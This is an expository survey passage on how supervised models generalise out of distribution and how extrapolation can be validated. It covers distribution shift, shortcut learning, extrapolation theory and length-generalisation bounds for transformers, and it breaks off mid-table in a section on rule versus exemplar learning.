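# How supervised models generalise out of distribution, and how their extrapolation can be validated

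## What it means for a model to work outside its training data

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the right answer, or label, such as the name of the animal in it. Training produces a model, a function that maps inputs to labels. Spam filters, speech recognisers and programs that read medical scans all work this way. Once in use, a model is applied to unlabelled inputs, which often come from a different domain, meaning a source or setting with its own data distribution, such as another hospital, a newer camera or a longer version of the same problem. Researchers call success on such inputs out-of-distribution generalisation, and they disagree about why models sometimes achieve it. Anyone who wants to rely on a model in a new domain also has the practical problem of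 finding out how accurate it is there.

### A classifier and its test

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Each input $x$ is an X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Its label $y$, taken from the radiologist's written report, is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise. A neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, turns $x$ into a probability $p$ of pneumonia.

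The loss measures how bad that probability was. Here it is the cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p$ if the patient had pneumonia and $-\log(1-p)$ if not. For a healthy patient, a predicted 60% chance of pneumonia gives a loss of about 0.9, and a predicted 99% chance gives 4.6. Each training step computes the loss on a small batch of scans and nudges every adjustable number in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times.

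A large network can memorise its training scans, so a low loss on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Zech and colleagues therefore used 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training and 10% for choosing settings, and held back 20% for a final test. They split the data by patient so that no one's scans appeared in more than one set.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what such a held-out test licenses. It involves two quantities:

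$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

The empirical error $\hat R(f)$ is the average error over the $n$ test scans. It estimates the expected error $R(f)$, an unobservable average over the whole distribution that the scans come from. The estimate is sound if the test scans played no part in building the model, there are enough of them, and they are independent draws from that same distribution. This last condition is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

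The accuracy estimate from a random split can be very precise. With 10,000 test scans and an accuracy of 90%, its standard error is 0.3 percentage points. But the estimate applies to only one distribution, because shuffling puts the same scanners, kinds of patient and report-writing habits in both the training and test sets. If the network relies on some quirk of the hospital, the quirk is in the test scans too, so relying on it still improves the test score. Adding more test scans from the same hospital reduces the standard error but doesn't correct this.

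In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), which followed sensor systems in two mines, testing on a random split of the data overstated the score in deployment by up to 0.41. The models' ranking on the random split also did not predict their ranking in deployment, so it was not a sound basis for choosing between them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that anyone who quotes a score should justify the assumption that the test setting matches the setting of use, and that specifying a probability distribution does not justify it.

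### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by factoring the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in one of two ways: $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$.

In a *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH's were 47, and most of Mount Sinai's scans came from portable machines. If a given scan indicates the same thing at both hospitals, only the mix of scans differs. A model that had learned the correct $P(y\mid x)$ for every scan would need no correction. Real models are most accurate on the kinds of scan that were common in training, and a new hospital may send mostly kinds that were rare.

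In a *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ doesn't, as when pneumonia looks the same on a scan but becomes more or less common. In this case, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans were labelled positive, against 1.2% of the NIH's. If an appearance is four times as common among people with pneumonia as among people without, then by Bayes' rule a scan that shows it has a 68% chance of being pneumonia at Mount Sinai's rate and about a 5% chance at the NIH's. A model that still assumes Mount Sinai's base rate will therefore flag far too many of the NIH's scans.

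In a *concept shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input has a different right answer. This may also occur in the hospital data, because the three sources labelled their X-rays differently. The NIH used software with hand-written rules to extract labels from radiologists' reports, Mount Sinai used a statistical model fitted to 405 hand-labelled reports, and Indiana used human curators. Two identical X-rays could therefore have different labels, and a model couldn't resolve the difference by getting better at reading X-rays.

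Each type of shift is defined by what stays fixed, because other parts of the distribution can change together. In the label shift calculation, for example, $P(y\mid x)$ also changed, from 68% to 5%. A real move between hospitals probably keeps nothing exactly fixed, so it fits none of these categories exactly. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) also points out that the usual definitions of concept shift fail when the inputs of two domains do not overlap, since $P(y\mid x)$ can only be compared at an $x$ that occurs in both.

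### Why distance does not settle the matter

Inputs that do not overlap with the training data suggest extrapolation, which has a standard geometric definition based on the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For one variable, it is the range from the smallest value to the largest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction counts as interpolation if its input lies inside the hull of the training inputs, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. According to folk theory, neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

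New images nearly always lie outside the convex hull of the training images. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in some direction, and in a space with thousands of dimensions there is nearly always such a direction. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions: a new point will almost certainly land outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d=100$ that is some 11 trillion points. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 dimensions and only 50,000 training images. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lies outside the hull of its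 training set, the farthest by roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter. Classifiers still do very well on both test sets. Extrapolation in this geometric sense is therefore routine, even when the i.i.d. assumption holds perfectly.

One reply is that pixels are the wrong space to measure in. François Chollet has argued that natural images lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, and that networks interpolate along this surface. Balestriero and colleagues examined 30 of the 512 dimensions of a trained network's internal representation, and found only 1% of test images from the photograph collection ImageNet within the hull. This result is compatible with Chollet's argument, because a hull consists of straight-line mixtures of training points, while the surface may bend. For example, a new point on a circle can lie between two training points along the circle and still be outside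 the polygon that joins all the training points. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, concludes that both sides are probably right, each under its own notion of "between", and this seems correct.

Pixel distance is a poor guide in any case. As Yousefzadeh notes, a new background behind the same cat moves the image a long way. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, even moved CIFAR-10 test images onto the nearest point of the hull, where they ought to be easier on the folk theory. Accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. (The moved images are murky blends that people would struggle with too.)

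Even for plain numbers, whether an input lies within the range of the training data depends on how it is encoded. Freeborn recounts an experiment by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network to return its input unchanged, using only even numbers. The network worked on other even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, but its binary form is outside the training range because it ends in 1, while every even number ends in 0.

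Extrapolation is more usefully defined in terms of the task, as prediction outside the range or combinations that the training data covers. For example, a model trained on five-digit sums might be tested on ten-digit sums, or one trained on images of cows in fields might be tested on images of cows on a beach. Whether the model succeeds depends on what it learned from the training examples.

### Abstractions and heuristics

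A successful model may have learned an abstraction or a heuristic. An abstraction is a computation that represents the rule that produces the labels, so it stays correct when other features of the input change. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is correct on the training data because of some regularity there, and the model applies it wherever its cue appears.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy case. A network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. At least three rules therefore get every training picture right, and they come apart only when someone changes the pictures:

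| Rule | Random held-out test | Sizes randomised | Positions randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | right | right | right |
| Number of white pixels | right | unreliable | right |
| Position | right | right | guessing |

The simple network that Geirhos and colleagues trained had learned to rely on position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. But a model that relies on position would still pass a test that randomised only sizes. A heuristic extrapolates as long as its cue still predicts the answer, so success in one new domain does not prove that a model has learned an abstraction. It rules out only the heuristics whose cues fail in that domain.

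The two accounts also imply different errors when the cue and the rule lead to different answers. A model that learned the abstraction stays accurate, while one that learned the heuristic gives the wrong answer that matches the cue. For example, standard image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) shows how a single well-chosen input can separate two ways of learning. Suppose a red square is a "dax", and a blue square and a blue circle are not. Two learners can classify all three examples correctly and still differ on whether a red circle is a dax. A learner that uses the smallest sufficient rule ignores shape, because squares appear in both classes, and answers yes based on colour alone. A learner that goes by resemblance has no preference, because the red circle shares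 one feature with the red square and one with the blue circle.

In the X-ray study, the hospital itself is the obvious candidate for a cue. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. Because the two had very different rates of pneumonia, ranking patients by hospital alone put a random positive scan above a random negative one about 86% of the time. That ranking is useless at a third hospital. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) suspect that classifiers for COVID-19 use similar cues, such as the X-ray machine.

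*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) turns this into a definition by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment the label is independent of the spurious part given the core part. By this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the model is used. If a model will only ever be used at the NIH and Mount Sinai, the hospital is legitimate information about base rates. Other definitions exist, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has not agreed on one.

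Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. One of their examples is a network of ten units fitted to $x^2$ between −1 and 4. Its output is a chain of straight segments, off by at most 0.27 in that range, but beyond it the last segment continues straight while the parabola curves away. Their condition is hard to fault as a requirement for being exactly right everywhere, and they themselves distinguish exactness from accuracy. But it is too strict a requirement for being useful in a new hospital, where a model can do well without sharing the structure of that process if the cues it relies on still predict the outcome.

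The LessWrong post *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* proposes that networks consist of many simple learned rules and generalise by combining them in new ways. A commenter objected that the idea is unfalsifiable and so explains nothing. The objection holds for the general claim, since one can always credit a success to one more heuristic. But if someone specifies the cue a heuristic relies on, an experimenter can test the claim by removing that cue and measuring how the network's performance changes.

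A network can also use one rule on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small networks trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string satisfied both or neither of two rules: equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and proper nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On new strings with equal numbers but bad nesting, some followed the counting rule and some the nesting rule. A few answered by the first bracket alone, a heuristic that misclassifies half of the training strings that satisfy neither rule. Those few could not have reached 99% by using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early in training, and that the network suppresses it on familiar inputs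 but follows it on unfamiliar ones. They saw this only in the shallowest networks, trained without a common penalty on large weights, so it may be rare. Still, it means that a heuristic with no visible effect on the usual test can determine a network's answers on other kinds of input.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a default for such cases, adapted from a 1903 maxim about animal behaviour: do not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains the result. This sensibly places the burden of proof on those who claim the ability, but provides no way to meet it. We would expect high accuracy on familiar data under either explanation, and more data of the same kind may not help, since rival rules can fit all of it equally well. A further check is needed to tell them apart, or at least to show whether the model will be right where someone means to use it.

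## Theory: what training data leaves undecided about new inputs

In some simple settings, such as extending a curve past the last data point or handling strings longer than any seen in training, mathematicians can calculate how many labelled examples are needed to choose between rules that fit the training data equally well. They can also predict what a neural network will do on inputs for which those rules give different outputs.

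### Two rules that fit the same window

The sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!},$$

are almost the same curve between −π and π, where the gap between them never exceeds 0.007. Further out they part quickly. At 3π sine has returned to 0, while the polynomial is close to 800.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) used this pair to test how models extrapolate. They fitted each model to noise-free samples of sine from [−π, π] and tested it on [π, 3π]. The model received either the raw number $x$ or $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as input.

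| Model | Input | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | $(\sin x,\cos x)$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | $(\sin x,\cos x)$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |

TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables of numbers. It takes the labelled examples as part of its input, so its parameters were not updated. Errors are mean absolute errors as a percentage of the mean absolute value of the correct answers, so a model that always answered 0 would score 100%. Given raw $x$, both models had errors above 100%.

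The pair works because it places every number on a circle, with $x$ and $x+2\pi$ at the same point. The training inputs cover the whole circle, so extrapolation along the number line becomes interpolation around the circle. The models only had to copy $\sin x$, which is itself the right answer. The experiment is therefore not evidence that helpful inputs are easy to find, but it does show that errors inside the window can be equally small for a model that extrapolates and one that doesn't.

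A pretrained model can also be biased towards one way of continuing the data. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a time-series forecasting model, raw samples of sine, its error was only 8.9%. When they gave it samples of the polynomial instead, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of 9.5% against sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its accuracy on sine therefore came from a bias towards sine waves that happened to match the data.

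### How many points it takes to choose

With noisy labels, even an ideal method may be unable to choose. Suppose that one of two known rules, $P_1$ or $P_2$, produced the data, and that the root-mean-square gap between them over the training window is at most $\varepsilon$. Each label is the true rule's value plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method $T$ of choosing between the rules from $n$ labelled points in the window,

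$$\min_{k\in\{1,2\}}\Pr\big[T\text{ picks }P_k\text{ when }P_k\text{ is true}\big]\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

The standard proof treats the $n$ labels as one point in $n$-dimensional space. The point scatters around one centre if $P_1$ is true and around another if $P_2$ is true, and the two centres are typically no more than $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$ apart. No method can beat picking the nearer centre, which fails whenever noise moves the point more than halfway towards the wrong one. The bound applies to comparing training losses, scoring on held-out data and cross-validation (which holds out each part of the data in turn), because all three use only points from the window.

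If $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the bound with 100 points is $\Phi(0.25)$, or about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Being right 95% of the time requires $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon/2\sigma\ge 1.645$, which takes about 4,330 points. Where the gap between the rules is 0.2, or 20 times as large, the same calculation gives 11 points, because the number needed falls with the square of the gap. Sine and its polynomial differ by 0.2 at about $x=4.3$, not far beyond the edge of the window at 3.14.

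Older "no free lunch" theorems also conclude that data alone cannot justify a prediction, but they assume that any function is possible. Two smooth functions can agree on the training data and still differ on new inputs, so the usual reply to those theorems, that real functions are smooth or simple, does not resolve the problem here.

However, the bound places no limit when there is no noise, and the sine experiment had none, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The samples were enough to determine which of the two curves was right, but the network given raw $x$ still extrapolated wrongly. So a model can fail on new inputs either because the data don't determine the answer, or because they do and the model still extrapolates differently.

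The same failure can occur with real data. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict the orbital periods of 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, then tested them on 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is a linear function of the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. A linear regression on those logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets. A neural network had an error of 79.0% when given the raw numbers and 60.9% when given the logarithms, although both versions were within 7% on the nearer planets. Extrapolating accurately therefore required both the right inputs and a model that continued the linear relationship beyond the training data.

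A partly correct assumption can make extrapolation worse than no assumption. On an artificial periodic task with four interacting inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave the network the correct circular encoding for only some of the inputs. Its error outside the training window was 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 with no encoding. An encoding with a frequency 10% off did help, but its error outside the window was about 30 times that of the exact encoding, even though it fitted the training window slightly better.

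Their own results also suggest that this does not require the true physics. They trained a classifier on tumour images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its tissue differently. It ranked a tumour image above a normal one 75% of the time. Correcting the colours with a physical model of how dyes absorb light raised that to 98%. Standardising each image's colour channels, which uses no dye physics, did just as well.

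### Labels from just outside the window

Rival rules may separate quickly beyond the training data, so a few labels from there can distinguish them as well as thousands from inside. Suppose the two rules are at least $ru$ apart at distance $u$ past the edge. The average of $u^2$ over a strip of width $\delta$ is $\delta^2/3$, so the root-mean-square gap over the strip is at least $r\delta/\sqrt3$. A strip of width $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon/r$ has at least as large a gap as the whole training window. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $r=1$, that width is 0.017. Widening the strip to 0.35 raises the gap to at least 0.2, and about 11 points there distinguish the rules as well as 4,330 from the training window.

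Aguilar and colleagues used this to select models. They trained each candidate on an inner window and kept the one with the lowest error on labelled points from a strip at the edge. They ran 300 trials on the sine function, with candidates that used the circular encoding, the raw input, or polynomials of degree 7 or 9. Selecting by error on the strip chose the circular encoding in every trial. Cross-validation inside the window chose it in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the other 56. The contrast held when they varied the noise a thousandfold.

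The method needs no new data, since the strip can come from the outermost part of an existing dataset. But it compares only the candidates on the list, and in these trials the list included the right one. The strip also only enlarges the window, so two rules that agree on both the window and the strip remain indistinguishable, however much they differ farther out. For photographs, the edge is hard to locate, and nearly all new ones lie outside the convex hull of the training set anyway.

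### What networks do far from the data

A network's architecture and training determine its outputs on new inputs where the data leave them undecided. Many networks are built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output eventually follows a straight line.

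In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that a network's output soon becomes nearly linear as inputs move away from the origin along a ray. The theorem covers two-layer networks in an idealised regime, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. At distance $t$ from the origin, the slope along the ray differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output beyond the training range.

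These networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots, but they extrapolated linear functions provided the training data extended from the origin in every direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to negative values, the errors grew much larger, although linear regression could have recovered the rule from the same data. The researchers suggest that spurious features do harm in a similar way. If every camel in the training photographs stands in a desert, the photographs lack some combinations of features, much as the restricted data lacked some directions.

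A network's error outside its training range depends on the type of unit it uses. Rocha and colleagues, whose ReLU network continued $x^2$ as a straight line, also fitted networks with other units to $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Sigmoid units saturate, and the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are standard in language models, flatten out on one side only. The GELU network grew without limit in both directions because some of its units grew to the left and others to the right. At $x=\pm200$ it gave about 1,100 and 1,200 instead of 40,000.

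A network can continue a curve correctly if its units' activation functions already have the right shape. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Similarly, some graph neural networks find shortest paths on graphs larger than any they trained on. According to Xu and colleagues, this is because the designers built the algorithm's nonlinear steps into the network, leaving it only linear steps to learn.

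In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of image and text models tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is close to the best answer a network could give without using its input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. Across eight datasets, the easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the outputs were to the constant.

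Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. After training, the matrices respond strongly to the few directions that familiar inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs align less well with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. When the signal was set to zero, the biases alone gave almost exactly the best constant answer. Networks trained to predict their own uncertainty predicted higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which simple shrinkage of every output would not explain.

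This drift can make a model cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a ten-class image model to predict the reward of each choice, with 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A blind guess earns $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ on average, so a model that reverts to its constant prediction will abstain. The model abstained more often as they added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier kept guessing because its training doesn't teach it when abstaining earns more.

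The constant that a model's predictions drift towards on unfamiliar inputs reflects the training labels, which may be a poor guide in the new domain. A pneumonia model trained at Mount Sinai would drift towards that hospital's high rate of positive scans, which would greatly overestimate the rate at the NIH. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in some respects than an extreme prediction, because a plausible number arouses less suspicion.

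The straight-line and constant results are compatible. Rocha and colleagues expect predictions to grow without limit in networks with unbounded outputs, few inputs and no normalisation (layers that rescale the signal). A classifier's probabilities are bounded, and normalisation keeps internal signals within bounds. The experiments also moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved outward along a ray, making the input values ever larger, while Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise, or replaced photographs with sketches. Kang and colleagues cannot yet say exactly when predictions will drift towards a constant, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the network, are a known exception.

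### Whether extrapolation requires the exact rule

The function $|x|$ consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. If trained on a range that includes the corner, the network extrapolates with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues conclude from such cases that extrapolation requires a network that can represent the true function and training data that are enough to identify it among the functions the network can represent. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets the first condition, but training data that cover only three teeth fail the second, and the network will not produce the other forty-seven.

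They use such cases to argue that a model must share the structure of the process behind the data, which they call structural equivalence. The parts of the model's computation and the ways they combine must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree by construction on every admissible input. A fitted curve does not meet this condition, however small its error on the training range.

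*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) provides a good test of this claim by studying holomorphic functions. These are smooth enough that a power series represents them around every point, even when the inputs are complex numbers. The exact values of such a function on a small interval determine how it continues. The solutions of many differential equations used in science and engineering are holomorphic functions of the equations' parameters.

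They suppose that a model trains on $m$ random points, with every input variable between −1 and 1, and then faces inputs between $-\omega$ and $\omega$, where $\omega>1$. For sufficiently smooth functions, and apart from the effect of noise and some logarithmic factors, the largest error on the wider range shrinks at least as fast as $m^{1-1/p}$. The number $p$, between 0 and 1, must satisfy

$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1}-1\big)\sum_i b_i<\eta,\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}.$$

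Here $b_i$ measures how rough the function is in its $i$-th variable, and $\eta$ is a fixed allowance. The $b_i$ must also decrease quickly enough as $i$ increases.

With $p=1/2$, the error falls in proportion to $1/m$. The total roughness must then be below $\eta/2.8$ to widen the range by 10%, below $\eta/51$ to double it, and below $\eta/197$ to triple it, as in the sine test. If the function is smoother in some variables than in others, the range can extend much further in the smoother ones.

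Most earlier guarantees, including those for domain adaptation, add a penalty to the training-domain error for the distance between the training and test distributions. More data from the training domain cannot remove that penalty, so these guarantees are useful only for small shifts. Adcock and colleagues' bound instead falls towards zero as noise-free data accumulate, even if every test input lies outside the training range. In their experiments, a network that learned a formula for an aircraft wing's weight also became more accurate on shifted inputs as its training set grew, though more slowly than on inputs from the training domain.

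At every finite $m$, these models only approximate the function they learn and are never structurally equivalent to it, yet their error outside the training range remains limited. Rocha and colleagues' condition is therefore not necessary for useful accuracy on functions this smooth. They would not count this result as a refutation, because they would accept only exact agreement under an adversarially chosen shift.

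Exactness matters more when a model's outputs become its next inputs, because an exact step adds no error for later steps to magnify. Rocha and colleagues point out that an error of one part in ten thousand, too small to notice after one step, may become noticeable after twenty if each step magnifies it.

The smoothness result applies to the best fit within a family of networks designed to imitate polynomials, and ordinary training may not find that fit. The result also assumes that the target function is holomorphic, which the training data cannot confirm. A function that equals sine up to π and 0 beyond it fits the training window perfectly but is not holomorphic, so only the assumption rules it out. A physicist who knows the governing equation may have good reason to make this assumption, but a hospital training a model on labelled scans has no comparable equation to justify it.

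### Strings longer than any in training

Length generalisation is correct performance on sequences longer than any seen in training. Much of the theory concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which compute a result at each position in a sequence using information from earlier positions. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer can compute. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve.

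Huang and colleagues later proved a version of this for C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets nest properly and never more than four deep. It checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 up to every position, and is 0 at the end. They showed that an idealised learner will master any task a C-RASP program can perform if its training strings are long enough, but they did not say how long.

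For any given program size, there is a length $N$ such that any two different programs of at most that size disagree on some string no longer than $N$. A learner that had seen every string up to length $N$ could therefore identify the right program. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no algorithm can compute such an $N$, or even an upper limit on it, once programs have two layers.

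The proof starts from an equation in whole numbers, which one can always split into steps of the form $x=c$, $x+y=z$ and $x\cdot y=z$. For each equation, Yang and colleagues construct a program that accepts a string only if its symbol counts solve it. They represent multiplication, the hard part, by a string with $n$ copies of the symbol $x$ followed by $m$ blocks, each with one $y$ and $n$ copies of $z$, so that the number of $z$'s is $n\cdot m$. The program can compare running counts to check that every block is the right size.

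The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. If someone could compute $N$, they could try every string up to length $N$ and learn whether the equation was solvable. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, which settled Hilbert's tenth problem. So no algorithm can compute $N$, and $N$ must eventually grow faster than any computable function of program size.

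This result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside their attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier positions, but real computers do round. With fixed precision throughout, a transformer can count only up to some threshold, and Yang and colleagues prove that strings of exponential length are then sufficient to distinguish two transformers and, in the worst case, necessary. For example, a transformer with $p$ bits of precision can recognise strings that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter *a*. With 20 bits, no string of fewer than 1,048,576 letters distinguishes this transformer from one that rejects every string.

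Finite bounds do exist for some narrower classes. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied idealised transformers with one or two layers. Given any long string, they construct a short one on which two such transformers behave almost as they do on the long one, for instance by preserving the proportions of the symbols that receive attention. If the two transformers agree on all short strings, they must therefore nearly agree on long ones. The length of short string required grows with the number of symbols, the size of the weights and the accuracy demanded. These bounds are compatible with the impossibility result because Izzo and colleagues limit how abruptly the network's output can change, while simulating C-RASP seems to need abrupt changes.

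Yang and colleagues give the learner every string up to the chosen length, but real training sets hold only a sample. If the training examples are too short, adding more of the same length may not help. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which language models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers led to success on 60-digit ones, while adding examples beyond a certain number made little difference.

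Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, explain how, at fixed precision, agreement on strings up to a finite length can guarantee agreement on all strings. They compare the learned transformer with the correct one using a simple machine that reads a string and records whether the two have disagreed. The machine can stay in its current state or move forward, but it can never return to an earlier state. If $C$ is the largest possible number of forward moves, two transformers that agree on all strings up to length $C$ agree on every string.

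A random string of length $C$ will rarely take the machine all the way, however. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, each new symbol may have only a $1/s$ chance of moving it forward. For $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$, Henry and colleagues bound the error on longer strings by a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N\cdot\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C]},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)$ is the number of successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. Suppose there are two symbols and $C=10$. At $K=10$ the probability in the denominator is 1 in 1,024, and at $K=20$ it is 59%. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. Lengthening the strings much further achieves little, because the probability cannot exceed 1.

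Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks, then tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. One task is to decide whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. In a random string of 15 letters, that happens about three times in a million, so almost every example has the same answer. In a string of 50 letters, it happens about 60% of the time. Longer training strings often reduced the number of examples needed, as the theory predicts. But the constants in the bound are too large for it to give a realistic length for any particular model, and it assumes a learner that draws random settings until one fits the data.

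These proofs cannot show how often practical tasks are the hard case. Yang and colleagues' impossibility result needs only some hard programs at each size, and the ones they construct encode equations that nobody trains a network to solve. Checking brackets nested four deep also takes a two-layer program, but a short and simple one. Similarly, the bound on choosing between two rules gives the number of examples once the gap between them is known, but the gap between plausible rules varies from task to task. The evidence on how hard practical tasks are comes from training models on many tasks and testing them beyond the training range.

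## Experiments with small models trained from scratch

Researchers who invent a task know its true rule and choose the training examples. They can build a training set that several rules fit equally well, then test the network on inputs where those rules give different answers. This is hard with real data, because nobody knows the exact rule that links an X-ray to its label. Small networks also train quickly, so researchers can repeat the training dozens of times and measure how much the results vary by chance.

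*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trains small transformers on 16,384 examples and controls the fraction on which a shortcut gives the right answer. The shortcut is right on every example in one test set and wrong on every example in another, so a network that relies entirely on it scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A run counts as a success only if the network gets all 2,048 examples in the second test set right at some point during training. This standard is strict, but a network still meets it if its accuracy later falls.

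### Rules and resemblance

Psychologists have long studied whether people classify objects by a rule or by their resemblance to remembered examples. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths adapted these methods to test neural networks. Suppose that red things are called "dax" and blue things "fep". A learner is trained on one of three datasets and must then name a red circle.

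| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | red square: dax; blue circle: fep | no preference | no preference |
| Zero-shot | red square: dax; blue square: fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | red square: dax; blue square: fep; blue circle: fep | dax | no preference |

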